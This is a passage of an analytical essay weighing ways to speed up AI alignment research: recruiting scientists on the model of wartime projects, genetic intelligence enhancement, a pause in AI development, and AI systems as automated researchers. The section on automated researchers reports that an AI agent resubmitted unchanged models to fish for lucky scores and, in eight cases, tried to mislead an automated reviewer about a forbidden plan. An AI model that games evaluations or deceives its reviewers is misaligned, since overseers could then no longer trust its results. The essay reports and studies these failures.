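The war shows that scientists can quickly become useful outside their own subject, but many of them had not moved as far as their job titles suggest. Accelerator physicists, for example, already knew a good deal about radar electronics. In 2020, researchers who came to COVID-19 from the most distant fields did worse than those from closer ones.

The wartime projects also started from established science. Conant wrote that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that in the crisis "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Physicists had discovered fission before the war, and Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions of Enigma and explained their methods to the British.

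One of OSRD's failures shows what happens when some of that knowledge is missing. In 1941 doctors knew that penicillin could cure infections, but nobody could make enough of it. OSRD backed two solutions. One was to grow more of the mould that produces it, which was mainly a manufacturing problem. By June 1945 companies were producing nearly 650 billion units a month, enough to treat about 650,000 patients.

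The other was to make penicillin artificially. The chemists included many of the best in Britain and America, and some promised results within months. They first had to work out the structure of the molecule. Robert Robinson, who won the Nobel Prize in 1947, defended the wrong structure, and Dorothy Hodgkin settled the question with X-rays only in 1945. OSRD closed the programme without a practical method, and John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, found one in 1957. The wartime work helped chemists develop improved penicillins in the 1950s, but it was no use to soldiers during the war.

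| Project | What was known at the start | How people could tell it worked | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar at MIT | The basic physics, and a British magnetron | It detected aircraft | 2 months to the first tests |
| Enigma at Bletchley Park | Polish methods for earlier versions | The message was in readable German | About 4 months |
| The bomb at Los Alamos | Fission, and a controlled chain reaction | It exploded | 27 months |
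| Artificial penicillin | What it did, but not its structure | It killed bacteria | About 15 years |

The talented chemists who tried to synthesise penicillin during the war had generous government support and an easy test, but they failed because nobody understood the molecule well enough. Alignment researchers don't even have the easy test, at least for systems more capable than people. The physicists working on the atomic bomb could calculate how far they had to go, which nobody can do for alignment. After the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, they could work out that their experimental reactor would need 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

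Some alignment work resembles wartime radar development. Engineers can build a monitor for an AI agent, see which bad actions it misses, and improve the monitor. A large laboratory of able newcomers would probably speed this up. The war is weaker evidence that the same people could quickly supply a missing theory.

Alignment also lacks the shared sense of danger that scientists had in wartime. Conant thought that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." In 1940 Americans could read about the bombing of London every morning, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether there is a serious threat. Researchers' sense of danger may be easier to change than the science. Most top physicists joined the war effort before their own country was attacked, partly because colleagues they trusted had concluded that war was coming.

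### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth proposed in the Financial Times that governments confine the riskiest AI development to a single secure facility, which he called "the Island". A month later the economist Samuel Hammond argued in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the American government would bring the leading companies together and support research on controlling their systems. Demis Hassabis's idea of a team of scientific "Avengers" is similar.

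In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023), Gross and Sampat argue that people who invoke the Manhattan Project often choose the wrong part of the war effort as a model. They recommend the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) as a better model for some modern problems, such as COVID-19, because it managed dozens of projects at once. Their argument suits alignment too. When OSRD didn't know which method would produce material for a bomb, it paid for five and dropped two within about a year. An alignment agency could also back rival approaches, though without good tests it would find it harder to decide which to drop.

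Britain has come closest to acting on these proposals. In June 2023 it put Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Much of the institute's work is testing companies' models. Its Alignment Project has £27 million, and OSRD spent about 250 times as much, adjusted for inflation.

American officials have invoked the Manhattan Project mostly for purposes other than alignment. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like it to develop AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, to speed up science with AI. By late 2026 no government appeared to have started an alignment programme on a wartime scale.

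Such a programme would not be expensive by government standards. At OSRD's $380,000 per leading scientist, $1 billion a year would pay for about 2,600 people, more than six times the present field, though experiments on large models would cost extra. Finding 2,600 good problems for them would be harder than funding them. OSRD got many of its problems from military officers who knew exactly what they needed a device to do.

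## What could enhancement deliver, and when?

A weak form of enhancement is already on sale. In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics launched a model that ranks embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by predicted intelligence. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one would gain half of that, about 7 points, whereas Benson-Tilsen's target is 105 points, or seven standard deviations.

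### What choosing an embryo can add

The expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of *n* embryos is

gain = *E*(*n*) × √*R*² × √½ × 15

*E*(*n*) is how far, on average, the best of *n* random draws from a normal curve lies above the mean, in SDs. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the polygenic score explains, and its square root is the correlation between score and IQ. The factor √½ is included because the embryos are full siblings, among whom only about half of a population's genetic variation occurs. Multiplying by 15 turns SDs into IQ points. If the score explains 10% of the variation, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives 1.54 × 0.316 × 0.707 × 15, or about 5 points above the average for that couple's children.

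| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 19% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 24 |

Recent polygenic scores explain a little over a tenth of the variation in intelligence. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) put the best result among unrelated people at 11%. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) followed 10,000 white British children and found that their score explained almost none of the variation in infancy but 12% by early adulthood. It explained 15% of the variation in a common factor they extracted from tests at different ages.

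Parents, however, choose among embryos from one family. The gain therefore depends on how much siblings vary and how well the score predicts the differences between them, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A score can also pick up advantages that the genes didn't cause, because people with similar genes tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains. Siblings mostly share those advantages, so *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it especially important that embryo companies test their scores on pairs of siblings.

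In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues found that scores predicted cognitive traits about 60% more strongly between families than within them. If the 10% score is weaker within families by the same ratio, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5 points to a little over 3. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the training data come from Europeans.

Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation between siblings. The formula converts that into the company's 7 points, so the dispute is about the 19%. The company reached that figure by adjusting for the unreliability of the test it used, a two-minute reasoning quiz from the UK Biobank. If the quiz has a reliability of about 0.6, the unadjusted figure would be around 11%. The adjustment is legitimate in principle, since parents care about ability, not quiz scores, but it depends on the quiz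 measuring the right ability. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of only about 3 points from ten embryos.

In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Selection can produce a modest average gain and still often pick the wrong embryo. Even if the 19% is right, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more able one only about 64% of the time. Some embryos also fail to implant. If each has a 50% chance of becoming a baby, parents will often have to use their second or third choice, which reduces a 5-point gain to about 4.

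### Gains of several standard deviations

Selecting from more embryos helps surprisingly little. With a polygenic score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, a gain of 45 points from a single batch would take around 10⁴⁰ embryos, even if the normal distribution held that far out.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described a way around this in 2014. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Each round might take months instead of the twenty or thirty years of a human generation, and would bring together useful variants that no single embryo in the previous batch had together. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that, with a genetic score that explained about half the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos once would add about 12 points. Five rounds could add as many as 65 points, and ten rounds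 as many as 130. With a score that explained 10% of the variation, the same calculation gives at most 29 points after five rounds and 58 after ten.

Benson-Tilsen's estimate is similar. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he starts from a score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ and supposes that a laboratory could raise it by ten SDs. Since the score's correlation with IQ is roughly a third, IQ would rise by a little over three SDs, or about 50 points, which is less than half of his seven-SD target. Reaching the target with the same amount of selection would require a score that explains about half the variation, and geneticists would need much more data to produce one.

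Editing avoids selection, but it requires knowing more precisely which variants affect the brain. A polygenic score can work even if its variants are only close to those, because parents usually pass on neighbouring stretches of DNA together. An editor has to change the variant that has the effect. If each correct edit added 0.2 points, a figure invented for illustration, a gain of 105 points would take 525 correct edits. If only one edit in three hit the right variant, it would take about 1,600 edits in total.

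### What laboratories have done

Children whose parents chose them with polygenic scores have been alive since about 2020. The more powerful methods have got much less far:

| Step | In animals | In humans |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs from stem cells | Japanese researchers bred mice from them in 2016 | In 2025 an Oregon team made eggs using skin-cell nuclei, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes |
| Editing embryos or their source cells | Pigs with 69 edits, 59 of them to copies of one family of viruses | Three children, each edited at one gene, born in China in 2018–2019 |
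| Several rounds of selection in the laboratory | No published success | None |

The pigs are less encouraging than they look, because one set of molecular scissors could cut all the copies of the virus, while raising intelligence would require hundreds of different edits. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another embryo-testing company, thinks that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. He gives priority to making eggs from stem cells, since selection works poorly when a couple has only a few embryos.

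Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is correctly setting the chemical marks that switch a cell's genes on and off. The body resets these marks as it makes eggs and sperm. If a laboratory gets them wrong, an embryo with an excellent genome may still fail to develop. Nobody fully understands what the right marks are or how to produce them. He writes in *New cause area* that he is not a trained biologist and that his articles are not peer-reviewed, though he expects their main conclusions to survive criticism.

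### Side effects and untested extremes

All these forecasts add up small effects measured in ordinary people. A commenter on *FAQ* called it a "grave error" to assume that the effects will still add up without side effects when someone combines them all.

Farm experiments suggest that gains from selection can add up to large changes over many generations. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for its oil content, which rose from about 5% to about 20% over a hundred generations, far beyond anything in the original field. Chicken breeding shows the risk of such large changes. When Canadian researchers raised old and new breeds side by side, eight-week-old birds of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as those of a 1957 breed, but modern meat chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders could watch each generation grow up and stop using animals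 with obvious faults. Several rounds of selection in a laboratory would produce no adults between rounds, so nobody would see a fault until children had it.

Psychiatric traits are one possible side effect. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found that siblings with higher genetic scores for autism did better on general ability at 16, by about a tenth of an SD for each SD of the genetic score. A link this weak hardly matters for a gain of 5 points, but it might for a gain of 100.

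It is also uncertain whether selection would raise the abilities researchers need. *A genetic common factor underlying self-reported math ability and highest math class* presented a genetic score for mathematical talent separate from general intelligence, but the score explained only 0.39% of the variation in students' arithmetic results. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise arithmetic performance by about one point on an IQ-like scale. No genetic score exists for the ability to choose good research problems.

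### Could adults be enhanced instead?

A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and could be used on people who already work on alignment. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* proposes to "make alignment researchers smarter, then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment".

Benson-Tilsen's survey covers this and most other ideas. It opens with a table comparing them, and he says five times in one sentence that the numbers in it are made up. His reasons are more useful than his numbers:

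| Method | His main doubt |
|---|---|
| Editing genes in adult brain cells | Many cells would miss the edits and many genes have finished their work, so two or three SDs is an optimistic limit |
| Connecting brain areas with electrodes | Implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect probably needs over a million |
| Transplanting neurons | The surgery is risky, and nobody can grow high-quality neurons |
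| Chemical signals that restore childlike learning | The brain may have lost the necessary connections for good |
| Simulating a brain on a computer | A partial success could itself produce dangerous AI |
| Drugs, brain training, better sleep | They are too weak to raise the highest level anyone can reach |

*FAQ* argues that methods of enhancing adults would probably take decades to develop. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by comparing people who are already alive, but no comparable data exist for brain implants or transplants. A researcher who tries one on a volunteer may wait a year for a single data point, and even that is hard to interpret because volunteers get better at IQ tests with practice. Animal studies help little because nobody has a good measure of mouse intelligence that carries over to people.

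This is a reasonable case against expecting an adult method soon, but it doesn't show that reprogenetics will be faster. Both depend on discoveries that nobody has made, and a successful adult method could help researchers within a year or two of its discovery. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to adult methods if someone started a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### A timetable

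A commenter on *New cause area* estimated that an enhanced child would need at least 20–25 years to become an active researcher. Development time comes on top. Benson-Tilsen has guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible in five to ten years. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who is sceptical of enhancement, expects 15–30 years before anyone can use it widely. Counting from the end of 2026 and allowing a year for pregnancy and preparation gives:

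| Method | Ready | First births | Working researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, as sold today | Now | 2027 | 2047–2052 |
| Strong reprogenetics, on Benson-Tilsen's guess | 2031–2036 | 2032–2037 | 2052–2062 |
| Strong reprogenetics in wide use, on Millidge's guess | 2041–2056 | 2042–2057 | 2062–2082 |

The second row leaves out regulation. Since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos, and many other countries prohibit such trials. Even a willing regulator might want to watch a small group of children grow up before allowing thousands more. Doctors could check a toddler's health, but because genetic scores predict very little in infancy, they would have to wait perhaps ten years for a reliable sign that the child was exceptionally intelligent. A ten-year pause would move the dates in the second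 row to 2062–2072.

Some enhanced children might start research in their teens, as a few mathematicians have. That would save several years at most, and alignment may depend on judgement that takes longer to develop.

### Is one genius worth a thousand very able people?

The method that is ready now would add very few exceptional people. If 100,000 children a year each gained 5 IQ points, the number of them more than four standard deviations above the mean would rise from about three to about twelve a year. Roughly 260,000 people at that level are already alive.

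Strong methods would increase the number of exceptionally able people much more than weak ones, because the normal curve falls steeply. Raising 10% of a population by half an SD would make people more than four SDs above the mean about 1.6 times as common. Raising 1% by three SDs would make them about 50 times as common, so advocates mostly favour large gains for a few people over small gains for many.

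They also argue that, because nobody can safely test a solution on a real superintelligence, somebody has to understand the whole problem well enough to see that the solution will work. A thousand people who each understand a part may not be able to put the parts together or tell who among them is right, but one person of much greater ability might.

As with recruitment, this is more plausible if alignment lacks a theory than if it needs experiments. Funders already struggle to judge alignment research, and if only a person seven standard deviations above average can follow the reasoning, the rest of us would have to take the answer on trust. Benson-Tilsen wants many such people, who could check one another's reasoning. Some of them would surely prefer to work on something other than alignment.

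### Would they choose alignment?

At most about one in 650 people whose ability is more than four standard deviations above the mean now works on alignment. If enhanced people were no more interested in it, 1,000 of them would supply one or two researchers.

More of the enhanced people might work on capabilities than on safety. If those who joined AI companies split between safety and other work in the same proportion as Glass.ai found among current staff, there would be about 28 people in other jobs for each one in safety, and many of the 28 would be helping to make AI more powerful. Capabilities research can also use new talent more easily, because researchers can quickly see whether an idea improves the model.

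Benson-Tilsen calls this objection valid but thinks the benefits are larger. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that greater intelligence favours safety because a good outcome takes more understanding than a disaster does. People can build a dangerous AI by trial and error, but they may have to get a safe superintelligence right the first time. He expects abler people to see the danger more clearly, and AI researchers to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who are obviously cleverer than they are. He also asks critics whether they would want to make humanity less intelligent. If not, he says, the present level would have to be the safest, which would be an odd coincidence.

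That last argument assumes that safety rises or falls smoothly with intelligence, but the transition could be dangerous even if the result is better. The prediction that abler people will see the danger also has a poor record so far. Some of the most talented AI researchers believe the technology could kill everyone and are building it anyway, while others of similar ability think the fear is absurd. Upbringing may matter more than IQ. A child who grows up hearing serious discussion of AI risk is more likely to work on it, just as people in Chetty's study tended to patent in the technologies common where they grew up.

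### Children with a job to do

Parents who try this face a moral objection. A child can't consent to an altered genome, and a child conceived to save the world may feel obliged to try. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 2001 that people whose parents designed them might not be able to see their lives as entirely their own.

People already have children for reasons such as wanting an heir to a farm or a throne, and we don't usually think this wrongs the child if the parents also love the child and let them choose another life. Intelligence is useful in almost any life, unlike a trait that suits someone for one job. Nobody consents to an ordinary genome either. These replies are fairly convincing for embryo selection, which picks a child the couple could have had anyway. They are weaker for untested methods, because an error might harm the child for life.

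The commenter who doubted that genetic effects add up also feared a repeat of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen answers in *FAQ* that eugenicists wanted people in power to decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to choose freely and would oppose pressuring them. If he succeeds, funders will have no say in who is born or what they do. Respecting these children's freedom therefore reduces how much alignment research anyone can count on from a programme.

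### Millidge's objection

Millidge thinks enhancement would create a second alignment problem, harder than the one it is supposed to solve. We already know that people can be selfish and deceitful, and that power tends to make them worse. An AI developer can pause a model, copy it, return it to an earlier state, run thousands of experiments on it and read at least some of its reasoning, but nobody can do this to a person. Each enhanced child would also have a different character, so success with one would not carry over to the next. Parents could try selecting for kindness as well as intelligence, but they would wait twenty years to find out whether it worked. Millidge sees no hope that researchers could align people far cleverer than themselves if they can't align a machine that they built and can inspect.

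He also rejects the usual reason for trusting people more. He thinks human values come mostly from culture and reach us largely through language, so a language model can learn them too.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that a very capable AI might know what people value without caring about it. Enhanced people would have ordinary human brains and would grow up in families. Benson-Tilsen prefers them to simulated brains partly because a simulation's values could more easily be distorted. Enhanced people would also think at roughly human speed and could not copy themselves. Courts, elections and rival colleagues already restrain clever people, though imperfectly.

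Millidge also considers a much larger change than the alignment plan requires. He imagines spending $1 trillion a year to produce ten million people annually, some with IQs of 300 or more, on whom everyone else would come to depend. A few thousand people with IQs around 200 would not replace the rest of humanity. A handful of them could still do great harm by building a dangerous AI, and open access to the technology would make it hard to limit how many such people are created.

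He grants enhancement one advantage. The first children would take about twenty years to grow up, so their parents and teachers would have time to notice what kind of people they were becoming.

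## How do recruitment and enhancement compare side by side?

A funder can estimate what either option would add to alignment research by multiplying four numbers:

value = people reached × share who work on alignment × effectiveness × chance they start before AGI

For recruitment, the people reached are those who get an offer. For enhancement, they are the children born through strong reprogenetics. Effectiveness is the number of average alignment researchers each person is worth. All the figures below are illustrations:

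| | Recruitment, low | Recruitment, high | Enhancement, low | Enhancement, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who work on alignment | 2% | 20% | 0.15% | 5% |
| Effectiveness | 2 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| Chance they start before AGI | 81% | 90% | 2.5% | 28% |
| Value, in average researchers | 32 | 1,800 | 0.1 | 5,600 |

In both recruitment columns, hiring would cost about $1 billion over ten years, enough for 20 people at $5 million a year or 200 at $500,000. The estimates assume that a recruit was worth four or twenty average researchers in their old field and keeps half of that value after moving to alignment.

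The 0.15% in the low column for enhancement is one person in 650, the largest share of people above four SDs that alignment can now employ. The effectiveness figures assume that enhanced people are seven SDs above average in IQ, that today's alignment researchers average two, and that IQ has the invented correlation of 0.5 used earlier with the logarithm of research output. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, an enhanced person produces e^(1.5 × 0.5 × 5), or about 43, times as much as an average alignment researcher. If the standard deviation is 0.5, an enhanced person produces 3.5 times as much.

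Enhancement has the highest value in the table, 5,600, but only when every number is favourable. That value falls to 500 with the low figure for timing, and to 170 with the low figure for the share who choose alignment. These figures also depend on strong reprogenetics working. If the chance of that is only one in three, 5,600 becomes about 1,900, roughly level with the best case for recruitment.

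### How much time is left?

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. At a constant rate *h*, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A recruit could start within about two years. A theorist who then needs six years to produce something important, as the physicists in biology did, would do so in year eight. People born through strong reprogenetics might start work in 25 to 35 years.

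| Hazard rate | Even odds of AGI by | No AGI after 2 years | After 8 | After 25 | After 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2049 | 94% | 78% | 47% | 34% |
| 5% | 2040 | 90% | 66% | 28% | 17% |
| 10% | 2033 | 81% | 43% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 24% | 2029 | 58% | 11% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 2027 | 25% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Current forecasts cover this whole range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide). Ten months earlier he had thought it could be five to ten years away.

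In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence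 that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. That date could move back, since the change was largely due to one report. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He found that the real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew longer between June and October, but much more slowly than the fast forecasts predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, though, so he and METR were largely describing different companies.

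Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years stretch by the same factor, AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2035.

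A funder who can't choose between these forecasts should average the chances in the table, not the hazard rates. If hazard rates of 3% and 24% seem equally likely, the chance of 25 years without AGI is the average of 47% and 0.1%, or about 23%. Averaging the hazard rates gives 13.5%, which implies a chance of only 3%. Enhancement's value depends almost entirely on the chance that the slow forecasters are right, so evidence for the fast forecasts reduces that value only in proportion to how convincing it is.

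### Bringing a rescue forward

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he argues that it is still worth accelerating because nobody should be confident that AGI will come that soon. He thinks today's AI systems are good mainly at tasks for which they had a lot of human data to copy, and are still bad at learning from few examples and inventing new concepts.

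He then asks what it would be worth to bring a rescue forward from year 50 to year 40. The answer is the chance that AGI arrives in between:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 12.9% − 7.7% = 5.2 percentage points

At a hazard rate of 10%, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 1 percentage point. Lowering the risk of human extinction by that much would save about 80 million lives in expectation, so even the smaller reduction would justify a very large programme.

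The calculation assumes that the rescue works, that AGI would be fatal without it, and that the extra effort gains ten years. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of holding, the benefit falls to an eighth, or 0.65 points at the lower hazard rate and 0.12 at the higher. Even the smaller benefit is worth about ten million lives, but the effort no longer clearly beats other uses of the money.

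Recruitment does well on the same calculation. Bringing a solution forward from year 12 to year 10 cuts the risk by 5.8 percentage points at a hazard rate of 5% and by 6.6 at 10%. At the higher rate, this two-year gain reduces the risk almost seven times as much as a later ten-year gain. Benson-Tilsen would answer that recruits can't bring forward a solution that no living person can find.

### What kind of problem is alignment?

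If more people of the ability now available could solve alignment, recruitment is clearly the better option, because enhancement would supply similar help decades later. Alignment research is young and has had small budgets, so its slow progress so far may be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. A funder may not need the world's most famous mathematicians. It could pay for mentors and many good researchers, and hire a star only when the star's ability exceeds the break-even ratio.

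If alignment needs more ability than anyone living has, recruitment can't solve it, however many people accept, because adding people won't make up for the ability they all lack. Yudkowsky and Soares think we are probably in this position. They don't claim that enhancement is quick, and they want governments to stop superintelligence development while humanity finds a better way. If they are right about the difficulty, a 7% chance that enhanced people arrive in time is better than an 81% chance that recruits start work that cannot succeed.

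Their premise is hard to test, because very few of the ablest people have tried to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen's evidence includes his own years at MIRI and the failure of colleagues he considers cleverer than he is. A commenter pointed out to him online that how much intelligence a problem requires of an individual is only weak evidence of how hard it is for society. Maxwell probably needed more intelligence to find his equations than engineers needed to build a decent steam engine, but the steam engine took far more people and more failures. Benson-Tilsen guessed that alignment is hard in both ways. If so, enhancement would have to produce many exceptional people, and they would need time to make mistakes.

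Recruitment could provide some of the missing evidence. If the Mathematical AI Safety Institute hires thirty excellent theorists and they make good progress, the case for waiting for cleverer people would be much weaker. If they fail, their failure would be more informative than MIRI's, because MIRI rarely employed mathematicians of that standing.

Alignment might instead mainly need time. Researchers may have to study several more generations of AI before they know what a theory must explain, or their ideas may need years of criticism. More people would help somewhat, but neither recruitment nor enhancement would be as valuable as delaying AGI. This is partly why Colbourn came to prefer a moratorium to his own fellowship. He later suspected that nobody can make a superintelligence safe. If he is right, a temporary halt won't be enough.

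### What a pause in AI development changes

A long pause would help enhancement much more than recruitment. Suppose an agreement cuts the yearly chance of AGI arriving from 10% to 1% for twenty years, after which it returns to 10%. For enhancement, the chance of reaching year 25 without AGI rises from 7% to 48%. For recruitment, the chance of reaching year two without AGI rises only from 81% to 98%, because recruits were likely to start in time anyway.

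A three-year pause would raise enhancement's chance only slightly, from 7% to about 10%. It could still be very useful to recruits, who would spend much of their first year learning a new field. Someone who expects governments to maintain a pause for only a few years should therefore plan to rely on recruited researchers during that time.

Benson-Tilsen also considers a pause a top priority, but asks what people would do with it. If enhancement is the long-term solution, speeding it up by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Another advocate of enhancement, whose company develops gene-editing methods, still thinks that smart people working on alignment now are the most likely to solve it. He would regret a pause that began before anyone had a plan for using it.

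Enhancement might also make a pause easier to defend, since abler scientists could supply some of the benefits people want from AGI. The promise of this could help even before any of the children grew up, though Benson-Tilsen admits he can't tell how much.

Calls for a pause have grown more urgent. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide halt followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano also called for a pause in November 2026, thezvi reports, and warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. On that timescale even a brilliant recruit would have little chance to contribute. But a pause would need strict enforcement for decades, and governments that acquired the power to enforce it might misuse that power.

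### AI systems as alignment researchers

Many people at AI companies plan for the next generation of AI systems, rather than recruits or enhanced people, to do most of the remaining research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited version of this plan with Claude Opus 4.8. The model is made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold fellowships. The researchers asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five copies worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and saw how it scored on three to five standard tests. The copy then tried again, and could build on the other copies' results.

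The score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the result on even one test scored zero overall. The researchers also kept one test hidden, and the best methods improved the results on it for all ten behaviours.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Running five copies of the AI for that long at $4 an hour each costs about $130, not counting the chips used for training. A person at $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200 per idea. Giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't improve its results.

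The comparison was uneven because the people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also acknowledge that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, so the experiment doesn't show what an exceptional recruit would have achieved.

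Of the AI's 1,601 methods, 39 were flagged as cheating. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result.

Another test came closer to what the companies plan to do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The score covered only ten behaviours the researchers had chosen, so it could not detect misalignment that nobody had thought to measure.

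AI systems did much worse when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days and $3,000 for running the model. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

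The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and started in sensible directions, but then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it, and they finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

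Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the markers knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Companies have released stronger models since.

Together, the two experiments show that AI could search quickly for a method once people had defined success, but was poor at choosing evidence and noticing that a project needed a new direction. Recruiters hope to find much the same abilities in exceptional people. For now, AI may therefore make such people more valuable, since one good judge of research questions can direct many cheap AI assistants. Colbourn's fellow would have earned $2,500 an hour, and an hour of that pay would run one of the AI researchers for 625 hours.

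This advantage may not last. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own, but that progress could accelerate further. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If that result holds up, it is hard to argue that AI can't help with deep theory. But computers can check a mathematical proof, and nobody has yet stated alignment as a theorem.

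People also have to trust the answer. Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues argued in 2026 that automated researchers are most dangerous where people judge the work badly, because the AI's errors can pass unnoticed. A funder who favours AI researchers therefore has a reason to recruit people as well, since somebody has to design the tests and recognise convincing mistakes.

Enhancement could be a backup if this plan fails. If AI progress stalls, AI will be less able to solve alignment for us, but enhanced children will have more time to grow up. They will arrive too late to matter if AI systems soon become excellent researchers, because AGI is then probably close.

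### Where the money goes

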